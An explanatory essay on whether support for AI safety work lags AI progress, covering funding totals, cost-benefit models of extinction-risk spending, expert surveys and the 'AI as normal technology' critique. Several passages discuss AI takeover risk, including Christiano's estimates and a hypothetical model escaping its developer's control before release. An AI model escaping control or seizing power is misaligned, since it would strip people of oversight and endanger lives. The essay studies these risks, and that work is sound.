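# Whether Support for AI Safety Work Lags Behind AI Progress, and Why It Might

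## What support for AI safety work means and how a lag is measured

AI safety work is the research, testing, standards and policy meant to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. Such harm ranges from a chatbot helping someone build a weapon to human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, which are known as existential risks. Capabilities work is the research and investment meant to make AI systems more able. Much of it happens at the frontier AI companies, the few firms that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many researchers argue that the public attention, money, staff and law behind safety work have not kept up with capabilities work. Others disagree, and much of the disagreement is about what to count and what to compare it with.

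### What counts as AI safety work

AI safety has no standard definition, so the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, wrote its own to count safety papers. Under the rule in ETO's *How we define AI safety*, a paper counts if its main subject is getting AI systems to do their intended job in real conditions with few bad side effects. This includes work on aligning systems with human intentions, on bias, on explaining a model's decisions and on keeping the model accurate when its inputs change. For example, a method to stop a credit-scoring program from discriminating would qualify. Most policy research doesn't count, because it tries to change the incentives of the people who build AI rather than the systems themselves.

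Other people apply the term "AI safety" to work on existential risk and little else. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that some in the field had criticized the term's extension to matters such as bias, while others had praised it. The terminology also changes, as when the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025.

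Estimates of AI safety funding for the same year can differ widely. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a survey of grant databases posted on the forum LessWrong, counted research on the risks of advanced AI and left out fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs. Its total for 2024 was $111.2 million, of which $63.6 million came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million for 2024, covering technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people). By its own count, then, this one funder committed about 50% more than the survey's estimate for the entire field.

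The wider scope probably explains some of the gap, and unpublished grants may explain some more. But totals from published lists can also be too high. The *AI safety funder bulletin* added up Coefficient Giving's public grants for 2025 and got about $400 million, while the foundation itself reports $351 million. Yearly totals also depend on when a grant is counted. The foundation's grantmakers recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. Counting the money when it is promised puts it all in one year, while counting it as it is spent spreads it over three. A tally of technical alignment research alone (work on making AI systems follow their users' intentions) would leave the grant out, because Epoch AI produces data and benchmarks.

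Neither 2024 total includes what companies spend on their own safety teams. The LessWrong survey put that at about $32 million a year for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and a smaller firm, Conjecture, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It multiplied the size of each team by a typical wage, then doubled the result for overheads. The survey also cites a rough calculation that universities contribute about as much as the field's charities, even after a steep discount for the large amount of university research that touches on safety without aiming at it. Counting companies and universities would roughly double the survey's total.

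### Public, institutional and professional support

Support for AI safety work can rise among some groups while it stays flat among others. Public support is what ordinary people think and want. Institutional support is the budgets, laws and staff that governments, companies and foundations devote to the work. Professional support is the number of researchers who take up the subject and the papers they write.

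Measuring public support also requires distinguishing concern from salience. Concern is whether people say they worry about an issue when asked. Salience is how high they rank it against all other issues, for instance when they name the country's main problem unprompted.

Voters can be concerned about AI even when the issue has low salience for them, meaning that it matters little to how they vote. For example, a hypothetical voter, Dana, tells a pollster that the country's biggest problem is the price of food. When the pollster then asks about AI, she says that it worries her very much and that someone should regulate it. In November she votes for the candidate who promises cheaper groceries, without knowing what either candidate thinks about AI. A legislator could correctly conclude from her answer on AI that a safety law would be popular, and from her vote that ignoring AI would lose no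 votes. American polls suggest that many voters are like Dana.

Institutional and professional support can similarly diverge. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) noted that several leading safety researchers had moved from charities and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI. A researcher who left a thinly funded nonprofit for OpenAI might then add about ten times as much to total spending, and might well be doing much the same work. Spending would jump while the number of people working on the problem stayed the same.

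### Three senses of "lag"

People who say that support lags may mean that there is too little of it for the risk. This is close to what charitable funders call neglectedness, which is how few resources a problem receives relative to its size. Judging whether support is too low requires an estimate of the danger and some idea of how much of it money could remove, so two people can agree on every budget figure and still disagree about the lag.

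They may instead mean that support grows more slowly than capabilities. One can make this claim without a view on how dangerous AI is, but it requires a way to measure AI progress, which is awkward.

Or they may mean delay, the time between a danger becoming visible and institutions acting on it. Two years is fast for passing a law, but AI changes every few months. More money later can't fully make up for a late start. Coefficient Giving argues that a grant today is worth more than the same grant in two years because organizations need calendar time to hire and plan.

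Level and growth are the easiest to confuse. In the invented figures below, capabilities and the safety spending that would be adequate both double every year, while actual safety spending triples.

| Year | Capabilities (index) | Adequate safety spending | Actual safety spending | Share of need met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $100 million | $1 million | 1% |
| 2 | 200 | $200 million | $3 million | 1.5% |
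| 3 | 400 | $400 million | $9 million | 2.3% |
| 4 | 800 | $800 million | $27 million | 3.4% |

Support here grows faster than capabilities every year, so it does not lag in growth. Yet by year 4 it covers about a thirtieth of the need, and the shortfall has widened from $99 million to $773 million. The share of the need that is met grows by half each year, so spending first becomes adequate in year 13. Whether that is soon enough depends on when the danger arrives. The shortfall and the year it closes also depend on the "adequate" column, which nobody can observe. If that column started at $1 million instead of $100 million, the same spending would be adequate from the first year.

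Research papers have roughly followed this pattern. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which uses the broad definition described above, found that the yearly output of safety papers grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023, but that safety still made up only about 2% of AI research because the rest of the field was growing too. At three leading machine-learning conferences, by contrast, the safety share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, according to *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which used a language model to sort every accepted paper.

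### Yardsticks of technical progress

The simplest measure of AI progress is computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT, the rate was closer to sixfold. But computing power is an input, and counting chips misses the gains developers make by getting more out of the same chips.

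Pretraining loss is a more direct measure of the models themselves. Before a language model learns to answer questions or write code on request, its developer trains it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. Loss measures how badly the model does this on text it has never seen. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each fragment that actually came next, averaged over the whole text, so a perfect predictor would score zero.

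Companies usually keep these scores private. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published them for models going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), as a step toward shared safety limits. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) is an analysis of these figures written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The data covered 13 models that OpenAI had tested on a sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026 on, roughly seven times as fast.

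That doesn't mean that AI as a whole now improves seven times as fast. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), who published his own company's loss curve in reply in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, among other things. The writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss although they are almost three years apart, and that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from later training and the shift to models that reason at length. The flat stretch of the curve therefore hides a good deal of real improvement, which makes the contrast with 2026 look sharper than it should. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that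 the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but allows that it is possible, since OpenAI concedes that its test sample was small.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and security tasks and times them, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could no longer give reliable figures above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant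 to AI research were getting harder to measure.

Chips, prediction scores and hours of expert labor can't be converted into dollars of safety funding, so whether support is "growing more slowly" depends on how AI progress is measured. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments doubled in 2025, slightly slower than Epoch AI's figure of 2.5-fold growth a year. They will grow faster than that in 2026 if they nearly triple, as Coefficient Giving expects. If progress is measured by a loss curve, there is no clear way to say whether the same budgets are growing faster or slower.

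### How the complaint arose

The complaint started in a very small field. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which charts the field's events year by year, shows almost no activity until 2012 and 2013. In 2014 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California did nearly all the work. AI Impacts put their combined spending at $1.75 million, counting only organizations that set out to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. The foundation that became Coefficient Giving began funding the field in 2015. Very few philanthropists were thinking seriously about the risk then, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. The *Timeline of AI safety* records that in 2016 the foundation made AI safety a focus area, the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared and the Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley. On AI Impacts'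 count, more than 50 organizations had safety programs by then, and together they spent perhaps $6.6 million. At this stage the complaint was mostly about neglectedness, and donors and researchers addressed it to one another.

It reached a general audience in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In March an open letter asked companies to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. In May a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In October Bengio, Hinton and others asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* lists new funding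 from the same year: £100 million from the British government in April for a taskforce on AI models, $10 million from an industry body in October, and $10 million in grants from OpenAI in December. Britain's delay was five months if measured from the release of ChatGPT, or eight years if measured from the foundation's first grants in 2015.

Some people think support for AI safety work is still far too small for the risk, however quickly it grows. Others think the risk is overstated and support is already ample. A third group thinks support fell behind but is now catching up, led by charitable funding.

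## The view that support is far too small for the risk

People who hold this view usually start from what governments already spend to prevent deaths from other causes. Applying the same standard to a risk of extinction from AI, they arrive at a safety budget of hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Coefficient Giving, the field's main charitable funder, reports $351 million for 2025. If the argument is right, the shortfall is so large that the differences between competing spending totals hardly matter.

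### What it is worth to avoid a 1% risk of death

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) begins by comparing AI risk with Covid-19. The disease carried a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, and Americans responded by cutting back their economic activity, which reduced gross domestic product (GDP) by nearly 4%. Many experts think the risk of catastrophe from AI over the next decade is at least as high as 0.3%, so a similar sacrifice might make sense. Jones doesn't rely on this comparison, because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount to give up.

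The main argument uses the value of a statistical life, the sum a government is willing to spend to prevent one expected death. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, so on average one will die. If each would pay $1,000 to remove the risk, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death. American agencies use roughly that figure when they write safety rules, and they get it mainly from the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs.

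At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person. American GDP per person is about $85,000, so the average American should be willing to give up more than a year's output. The payment can exceed a year's income because it protects the rest of a life, perhaps 40 years. Jones estimates that if the danger arrives some time in the next two decades, the amount worth spending is about 5% of GDP a year. This assumes that the money removes the entire risk.

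### Jones's model

To allow for money that only partly works, Jones models a choice between consumption now and survival later. A representative person has income *y*, consumes *c* and spends *x* on reducing the risk:

maximize u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the benefit of consumption, and δ(x) is the probability of extinction, which falls as *x* rises. V is the value of future life to those who survive, and β discounts it because it comes later. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of T years. The best choice of *x* satisfies

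u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V

In other words, the person goes on spending until the last dollar buys only as much expected survival as it would have bought in consumption. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, the condition becomes

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where η is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Average consumption is about $56,000, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of it. Jones puts in a risk of 1% and an η of 0.01, which he considers low, and gets 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

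The full results need a formula for how the risk responds to money:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) · δ₀ + φ · δ₀ · e^(−αx)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀, and unlimited spending would remove a fraction φ of it. The parameter α, which measures how quickly spending reduces the risk, is hard to picture. Jones therefore calculates it from ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent an entire year's GDP on the problem, using α = −T · ln(1 − ξ).

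| Parameter | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove (φ) | 0.5 | 0–1 |
| Share of that removed by a year's GDP (ξ) | 0.5 | 0–0.99 |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives (T) | 10 | 5–20 |
| Weight on future generations | None | None |

None of the values for φ and ξ come from data on safety research, because there are no such data. Jones solves the model for the baseline and then changes one assumption at a time.

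| Case | Best spending (% of GDP a year) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
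| Life worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from the ranges above. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When he let the risk range up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. His main conclusion is that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

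### A break-even check

A shorter calculation doesn't use the model. There are about 340 million Americans, and at $10 million each, their lives are worth $3.4 quadrillion. A safety program that costs $1 billion is therefore worth its cost if it lowers the risk of everyone dying by about three in ten million. That threshold seems low, which explains why the view appeals to people who think the danger is remote. But the calculation doesn't show that $1 billion can buy such a reduction, or that the next billion would do as much as the first.

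Jones's own baseline fails this test. In that baseline, according to his slides from August 2025, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At the standard value of life, that reduction is worth 0.25% of $3.4 quadrillion, or $8.5 trillion. A year's GDP is about $31 trillion, so a government that used the standard value would not spend the money. Yet the recommended spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, more than a year and a half of GDP in total.

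The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. The formula uses ten years of spending to calculate the fall in risk, but only one year to calculate the cost. Counting all ten years of cost has the same effect on the best level of spending as dividing the risk by ten. So the table's answer for a 0.5% risk, 8.3% of GDP a year, is the best level for a 5% risk, and the 15.8% is the best level for a 10% risk. With a 1% risk and the other baseline values, the best level is zero. Spending 1% of GDP a year becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.6%.

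So Jones's conclusion still holds for anyone who accepts the survey of AI researchers he cites, in which the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. For someone who thinks the risk is 1%, it holds only if safety spending works better than the baseline assumes.

The first money spent on AI safety might achieve more than later money. Jones's formula makes the first billion dollars hardly more productive than the hundredth, so the answer tends to be either an enormous budget or nothing. If early money goes to the easiest and most useful problems, a modest budget can pass the test even when a vast one fails. The rough calculation with η = 0.01 allows for this. Its 1.8% of GDP, spread over ten years, is 0.18% a year, or about $56 billion. That is still about 160 times what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025.

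### Cost-benefit analysis without longtermism

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a similar conclusion using the cost-benefit analysis that governments ordinarily use. They wrote partly to correct an argument common among longtermists, people concerned that humanity's distant future goes well, that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Many people reject the premise. The argument also implies that governments should demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for a minuscule reduction in the risk. A government that cut Social Security to build underground refuges would soon lose voters' support. Shulman and Thornley therefore count only the deaths that would be prevented, as a transport department does when it considers a safer road.

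Shulman and Thornley base their risk figures mainly on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Since the world has fewer than nine billion people, an American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

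They then propose a package of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. This would save 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, and discount the total at 7% a year for a decade. The benefit still comes to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion would go to Americans already alive. Their best guess is a reduction of 0.5 points, which would make the package worth more than five times its cost.

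The 0.1-point estimate is the weak part of the argument, and Shulman and Thornley admit that they don't fully defend it. They ask readers to imagine a large set of possible worlds that differ only in the things we don't know about our own. The package would have to prevent a catastrophe in one in every thousand of these worlds, which they think is a modest requirement.

Most of the money in the package goes to biosecurity. AI safety and governance get up to $10 billion over the decade, or about $1 billion a year. By their method, that part pays for itself if it lowers the risk by about 1 in 65,000. That case is far easier to make than Jones's, but it supports a budget some 300 times smaller than 1% of GDP. Coefficient Giving alone would commit about $1 billion in 2026 if its AI grants nearly triple, as it expects. So two arguments for spending much more can lead to different answers about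 whether the gap is closing.

### What AI experts have asked for

AI researchers have mostly asked for a share of spending rather than a fixed sum. In 2023, Bengio, Hinton and others called for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety, a proposal that appeared in *Science* in May 2024. A share has the advantage that safety spending rises automatically with capabilities spending. Danial Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, a response to Jones's paper, puts AI investment at about 1% of American GDP. A third of that would be about $100 billion a year, the same sum that Jones's slides describe as straightforward to justify. The proposal in *Science* was for less, because much AI investment pays for chips and buildings rather than research.

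In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues, and about 70% already thought safety research deserved a higher priority than it had. The survey is now three years old, and respondents were judging a much smaller safety field and much weaker models than today's.

More recent surveys and statements concern the pace of development. In a survey reported by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping work on the most capable models. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. Wanting a slower pace doesn't necessarily mean wanting a larger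 safety budget, but the signatories work for the companies a slowdown would restrain, and they say the tools for slowing development don't yet exist.

Some researchers at these companies have also published estimates of the risk. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported a similar figure from a researcher at Anthropic.

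The starkest warning came from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI models on human ratings and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He had long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). But in Toronto in November 2026 he told an audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). He meant that AI systems would control what happens on Earth, and that a person who tried to stop them would do no better than a private citizen against the American military. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as adding that many people would be reasonably likely to die.

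A few days later, Christiano said in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of a takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if companies pressed ahead without precautions that slowed them down. A takeover need not kill everyone, so this figure can't be used directly in Jones's calculation. If a takeover had an even chance of killing half of humanity, a 10% risk of takeover would mean a 2.5% risk of death. That is close to the level at which spending 1% of GDP a year becomes worthwhile in the corrected model, and it is the risk over one year, while Jones's figure covers ten.

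Christiano's main remedy, however, is a pause rather than money. He wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take months and possibly a year. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he said he was speaking as a private citizen and conceded that few people share this view.

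### Doubts about the probabilities

All of this depends on numbers that nobody can check against experience. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, lists several biases that could distort the Grace survey. For example, people tend to push very small probabilities toward the middle of the scale, and their answers change with the wording of the question. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that researchers in an earlier survey gave answers that were implausibly sensitive to small changes in wording. If a respondent believes the risk is 1 in 10,000 but writes down 5% because it feels like a small number, the answer would support spending trillions when the respondent's actual belief would support spending nothing.

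Lashkari also quotes critics of the survey. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt objects that effective altruists worried about extinction funded, phrased and analyzed it. (Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good, has supplied much of the safety field's money.) Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main professional society for AI, complains that many of the questions took the perspective of people who expect disaster.

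The individual warnings have a selection problem too. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone is more likely to take a job in AI safety, and more likely to talk to a reporter about it. Ten alarmed safety researchers are therefore weaker evidence than ten alarmed researchers picked at random. The Grace survey has less of this problem because it selected people by where they had published, not by whether they worked on safety. The employees' statement draws on whole companies, but people chose whether to sign it.

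Jones's reply, which he gave to Gilson, is that nobody needs to think disaster is 90% likely before acting. He thinks even 1% is enough. The break-even check shows that 1% is too low on his own baseline figures, though his general point holds for cheaper programs. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that their estimates needn't be accurate, only above some low threshold. Not knowing the probability also isn't in itself a reason to spend less. Lashkari raises the possibility that people dislike unknown odds and plan for the worst plausible case. If they do, and if the effect of spending is known, uncertainty about the risk would raise the budget. Some critics argue instead that the risk is close to zero, which would put it below even a low threshold.

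How much to value a life is also open to question when everyone would die at once. In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) compares AI with asteroids, which could also kill everyone. By her estimate, the United States spent about $3 billion to cut the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out its population by 1.2 in 100,000. That is about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the benchmark Jones uses for a life ten years from now. Perhaps people care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths. Or perhaps they find tiny probabilities hard to judge and the government spends too little on asteroids as well, as someone who thinks support for AI safety is far too small would say. The asteroid spending is consistent with either explanation. Chevalier still calls Jones's central point, that society should be investing significantly against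 the risk, seemingly "incontrovertible".

### Doubts about whether the money would work

In 2022 NASA showed that it could change an asteroid's path by hitting it with a spacecraft, but nobody can yet say what would make a superintelligent AI safe, or what that would cost. According to Patel, Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping such a system under control, and he hopes that AI systems themselves will find the solution. If he is right, the most useful spending might be on computing power for AI systems to do safety research, at a time nobody can predict, and much of the money spent earlier could be poorly targeted.

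Some people inside the field fear that a sudden, large increase in funding would do harm. The forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* claims in its title that funding is over a thousand times too small ("ooms" are orders of magnitude). One commenter on the post noted that people who work on AI risk often accuse one another of making it worse, and would be very concerned if a government suddenly spent $100 billion a year. Jones's model leaves out this possibility, since it assumes that spending can be wasted but can never raise the risk.

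The model also assumes that a country can pay for safety without changing how AI is developed. Lashkari doubts this, because most of the proposals in the *Science* article would affect how companies develop AI. If safety means delay, AI's benefits would also come later. In a 2024 paper, Jones asked how great a risk of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth of 10% a year. He found that fairly cautious people should accept at most 2%, but as much as 25% if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases. The value of life that justifies a large safety budget can therefore also justify developing AI without delay, depending on how many lives AI would save and how soon.

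## The view that the risk is overstated and support is already ample

The case for a much larger safety budget holds only if the danger is real and money can reduce it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that AI will change the world fast enough to need drastic measures. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, says a few rich donors manufactured the public's fear. Other critics complain that talk of extinction takes attention and money away from addressing the harm AI already does. One can accept any of these objections and reject the rest, though people often treat them as one.

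### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can stay in control of AI without a technical breakthrough or drastic new laws. They call a technology "normal" when people and institutions shape what it does and how fast it spreads, and they include technologies as important as electricity and the internet.

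Narayanan and Kapoor separate four steps that forecasters often merge. Invention produces a new AI method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through the economy as organizations change how they work. Different things limit the speed of each step. If a model that reads scans better than any radiologist came out, a hospital would still have to buy a product built on it, connect it to patient records, satisfy a regulator, settle who is liable for a missed tumor and retrain its staff. A better model a year later wouldn't speed up any of this. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, which would give institutions time to adapt.

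They also consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea. They think policies based on fear of it, such as limits on who may release a powerful model, would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They would rather spend on resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

In a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is harder to restrict than nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation has been enormously expensive, but governments can more or less enforce it because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no such ingredient, its core techniques are well known, and anyone can download models that are only months behind the best. If restrictions delay access by only a few months, they argue, the urgent job is to strengthen defenses.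 Against cyberattacks, they want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and rewards for people who report flaws. A chatbot can supply instructions for a biological attack, but an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so they want sellers of synthetic biology products to screen orders better and governments to track dangerous materials.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't believe there is enough work on resilience. In November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which they wrote with Bommasani, called it the "most neglected" part of the defense against AI risks. So they are asking for a different mix of AI safety work, and probably for more of it. They dispute the size of the risk that people lose control of AI, and the usefulness of relying on alignment research and restrictions. They don't question the funders' motives, and their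 priorities overlap with the funders'. Coefficient Giving, for example, has put more than $150 million into biosecurity in 2026.

### How the argument has fared in 2026

The argument has held up fairly well on the economy. Thompson, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about safety, accepted that growth and employment had so far looked much as expected for an ordinary general-purpose technology.

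AI research is a harder case because the same company invents the technology and adopts it. Anthropic can use a new model to help develop the next one without waiting for hospitals or regulators. In May 2026 the company reported that Claude had written 80% of its merged code, according to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). METR later estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, "with substantial uncertainty".

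The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel treats METR's three months of work inside Anthropic as evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicts superintelligence by 2030. Salvaggio is more suspicious of METR's report because Anthropic commissioned it shortly before selling shares to the public and redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful.

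Narayanan answered this kind of evidence in September 2026, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research work Claude does. He argued that handing tasks to AI is not the same as automating a whole process, and that even an automated process need not bring faster progress. He compared research to programming, where many people had expected a year earlier that once AI wrote nearly all code, software output would explode and programmers would be obsolete. AI now writes nearly all the code on many teams, but they still need programmers, they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. Narayanan expects that in research, too, AI will take over whatever people can specify as a task, and people will do the essential but hard-to-formalize work between the tasks.

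The programming precedent is a weaker answer to METR's finding than to Anthropic's chart. The chart covers who does the work, and Narayanan says faster progress doesn't follow from delegation. But METR tried to measure whether progress had sped up, and found that it had. Narayanan could still reply that benchmark scores are a poor measure of progress. Kapoor and his co-authors see a widening gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In a test they published in July 2026, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the research papers written by AI agents. But better models have come out since, and Narayanan accepts that AI may soon overcome these limitations, so he doesn't rest his case on them.

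Narayanan and Kapoor have also made their claim more conditional. The 2025 essay rejected scenarios of sudden takeoff. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same. By September he was arguing that people could lose control of AI if this loop became fully closed, and that regulation would do better to target such a loop than the amount of computing power a model uses. He still doubts that the loop would produce superintelligence, because he thinks the main bottlenecks are outside the laboratory.

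In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams observes that each claim about imminent superintelligence combines a view of where AI is heading with a view of how fast and how far it will go. Narayanan and Kapoor now agree with much of the first view but dispute the second.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about speed, slow adoption protects people only from harm that comes from ordinary use. They concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt anything. A model that escaped its developer's control before release wouldn't have to wait either. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's response and the main published reply to the 2025 essay, also rejects the idea that society can label some risks "speculative" and put off preparing for them. If the defenses take years to build, waiting for the danger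 to become clear could mean starting too late. How long a hospital takes to adopt AI is therefore a poor guide to how much to spend on containing models inside the companies that build them.

### Whether donors manufactured the concern

Sacks wrote on X in November 2025 that public distrust of AI wasn't organic. He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of groups funded by billionaires from the effective altruism movement. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he cited research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced more than $1 billion in spending on existential risk from AI to a small circle of donors. It reports that he also cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

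The poll is weak evidence for the charge. China and the United States differ in many ways besides the presence of these donors, and someone afraid of losing a job to AI could give the same answer as someone afraid of extinction. The comparison would be stronger evidence if it showed that people in rich countries where the donors spend little are much less wary than Americans.

Weiss-Blatt's own work is more detailed. Her new map of the funding, *Nearly $3 Billion: Mapping the Money Behind the AI Existential Risk Ecosystem*, published in October 2026, totals $2.879 billion. About 71% of that, or $2.04 billion, comes from Coefficient Giving, and about $0.83 billion comes from everyone else.

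The total combines past grants, transfers and projections. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and that projection alone makes up about half of the foundation's share and more than a third of the map's total. Without it, the total falls to roughly $1.9 billion. Transfers can also inflate a sum like this. If one fund gives $10 million to another, which passes it on to a research group, counting both payments gives $20 million, although the group received only $10 million.

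Even after these corrections, the map is good evidence that a large part of the organized movement depends on one foundation. Fifty organizations that issue the same warning are less independent than they look if one donor funds most of them, and a journalist who quotes three of them should probably know about that donor.

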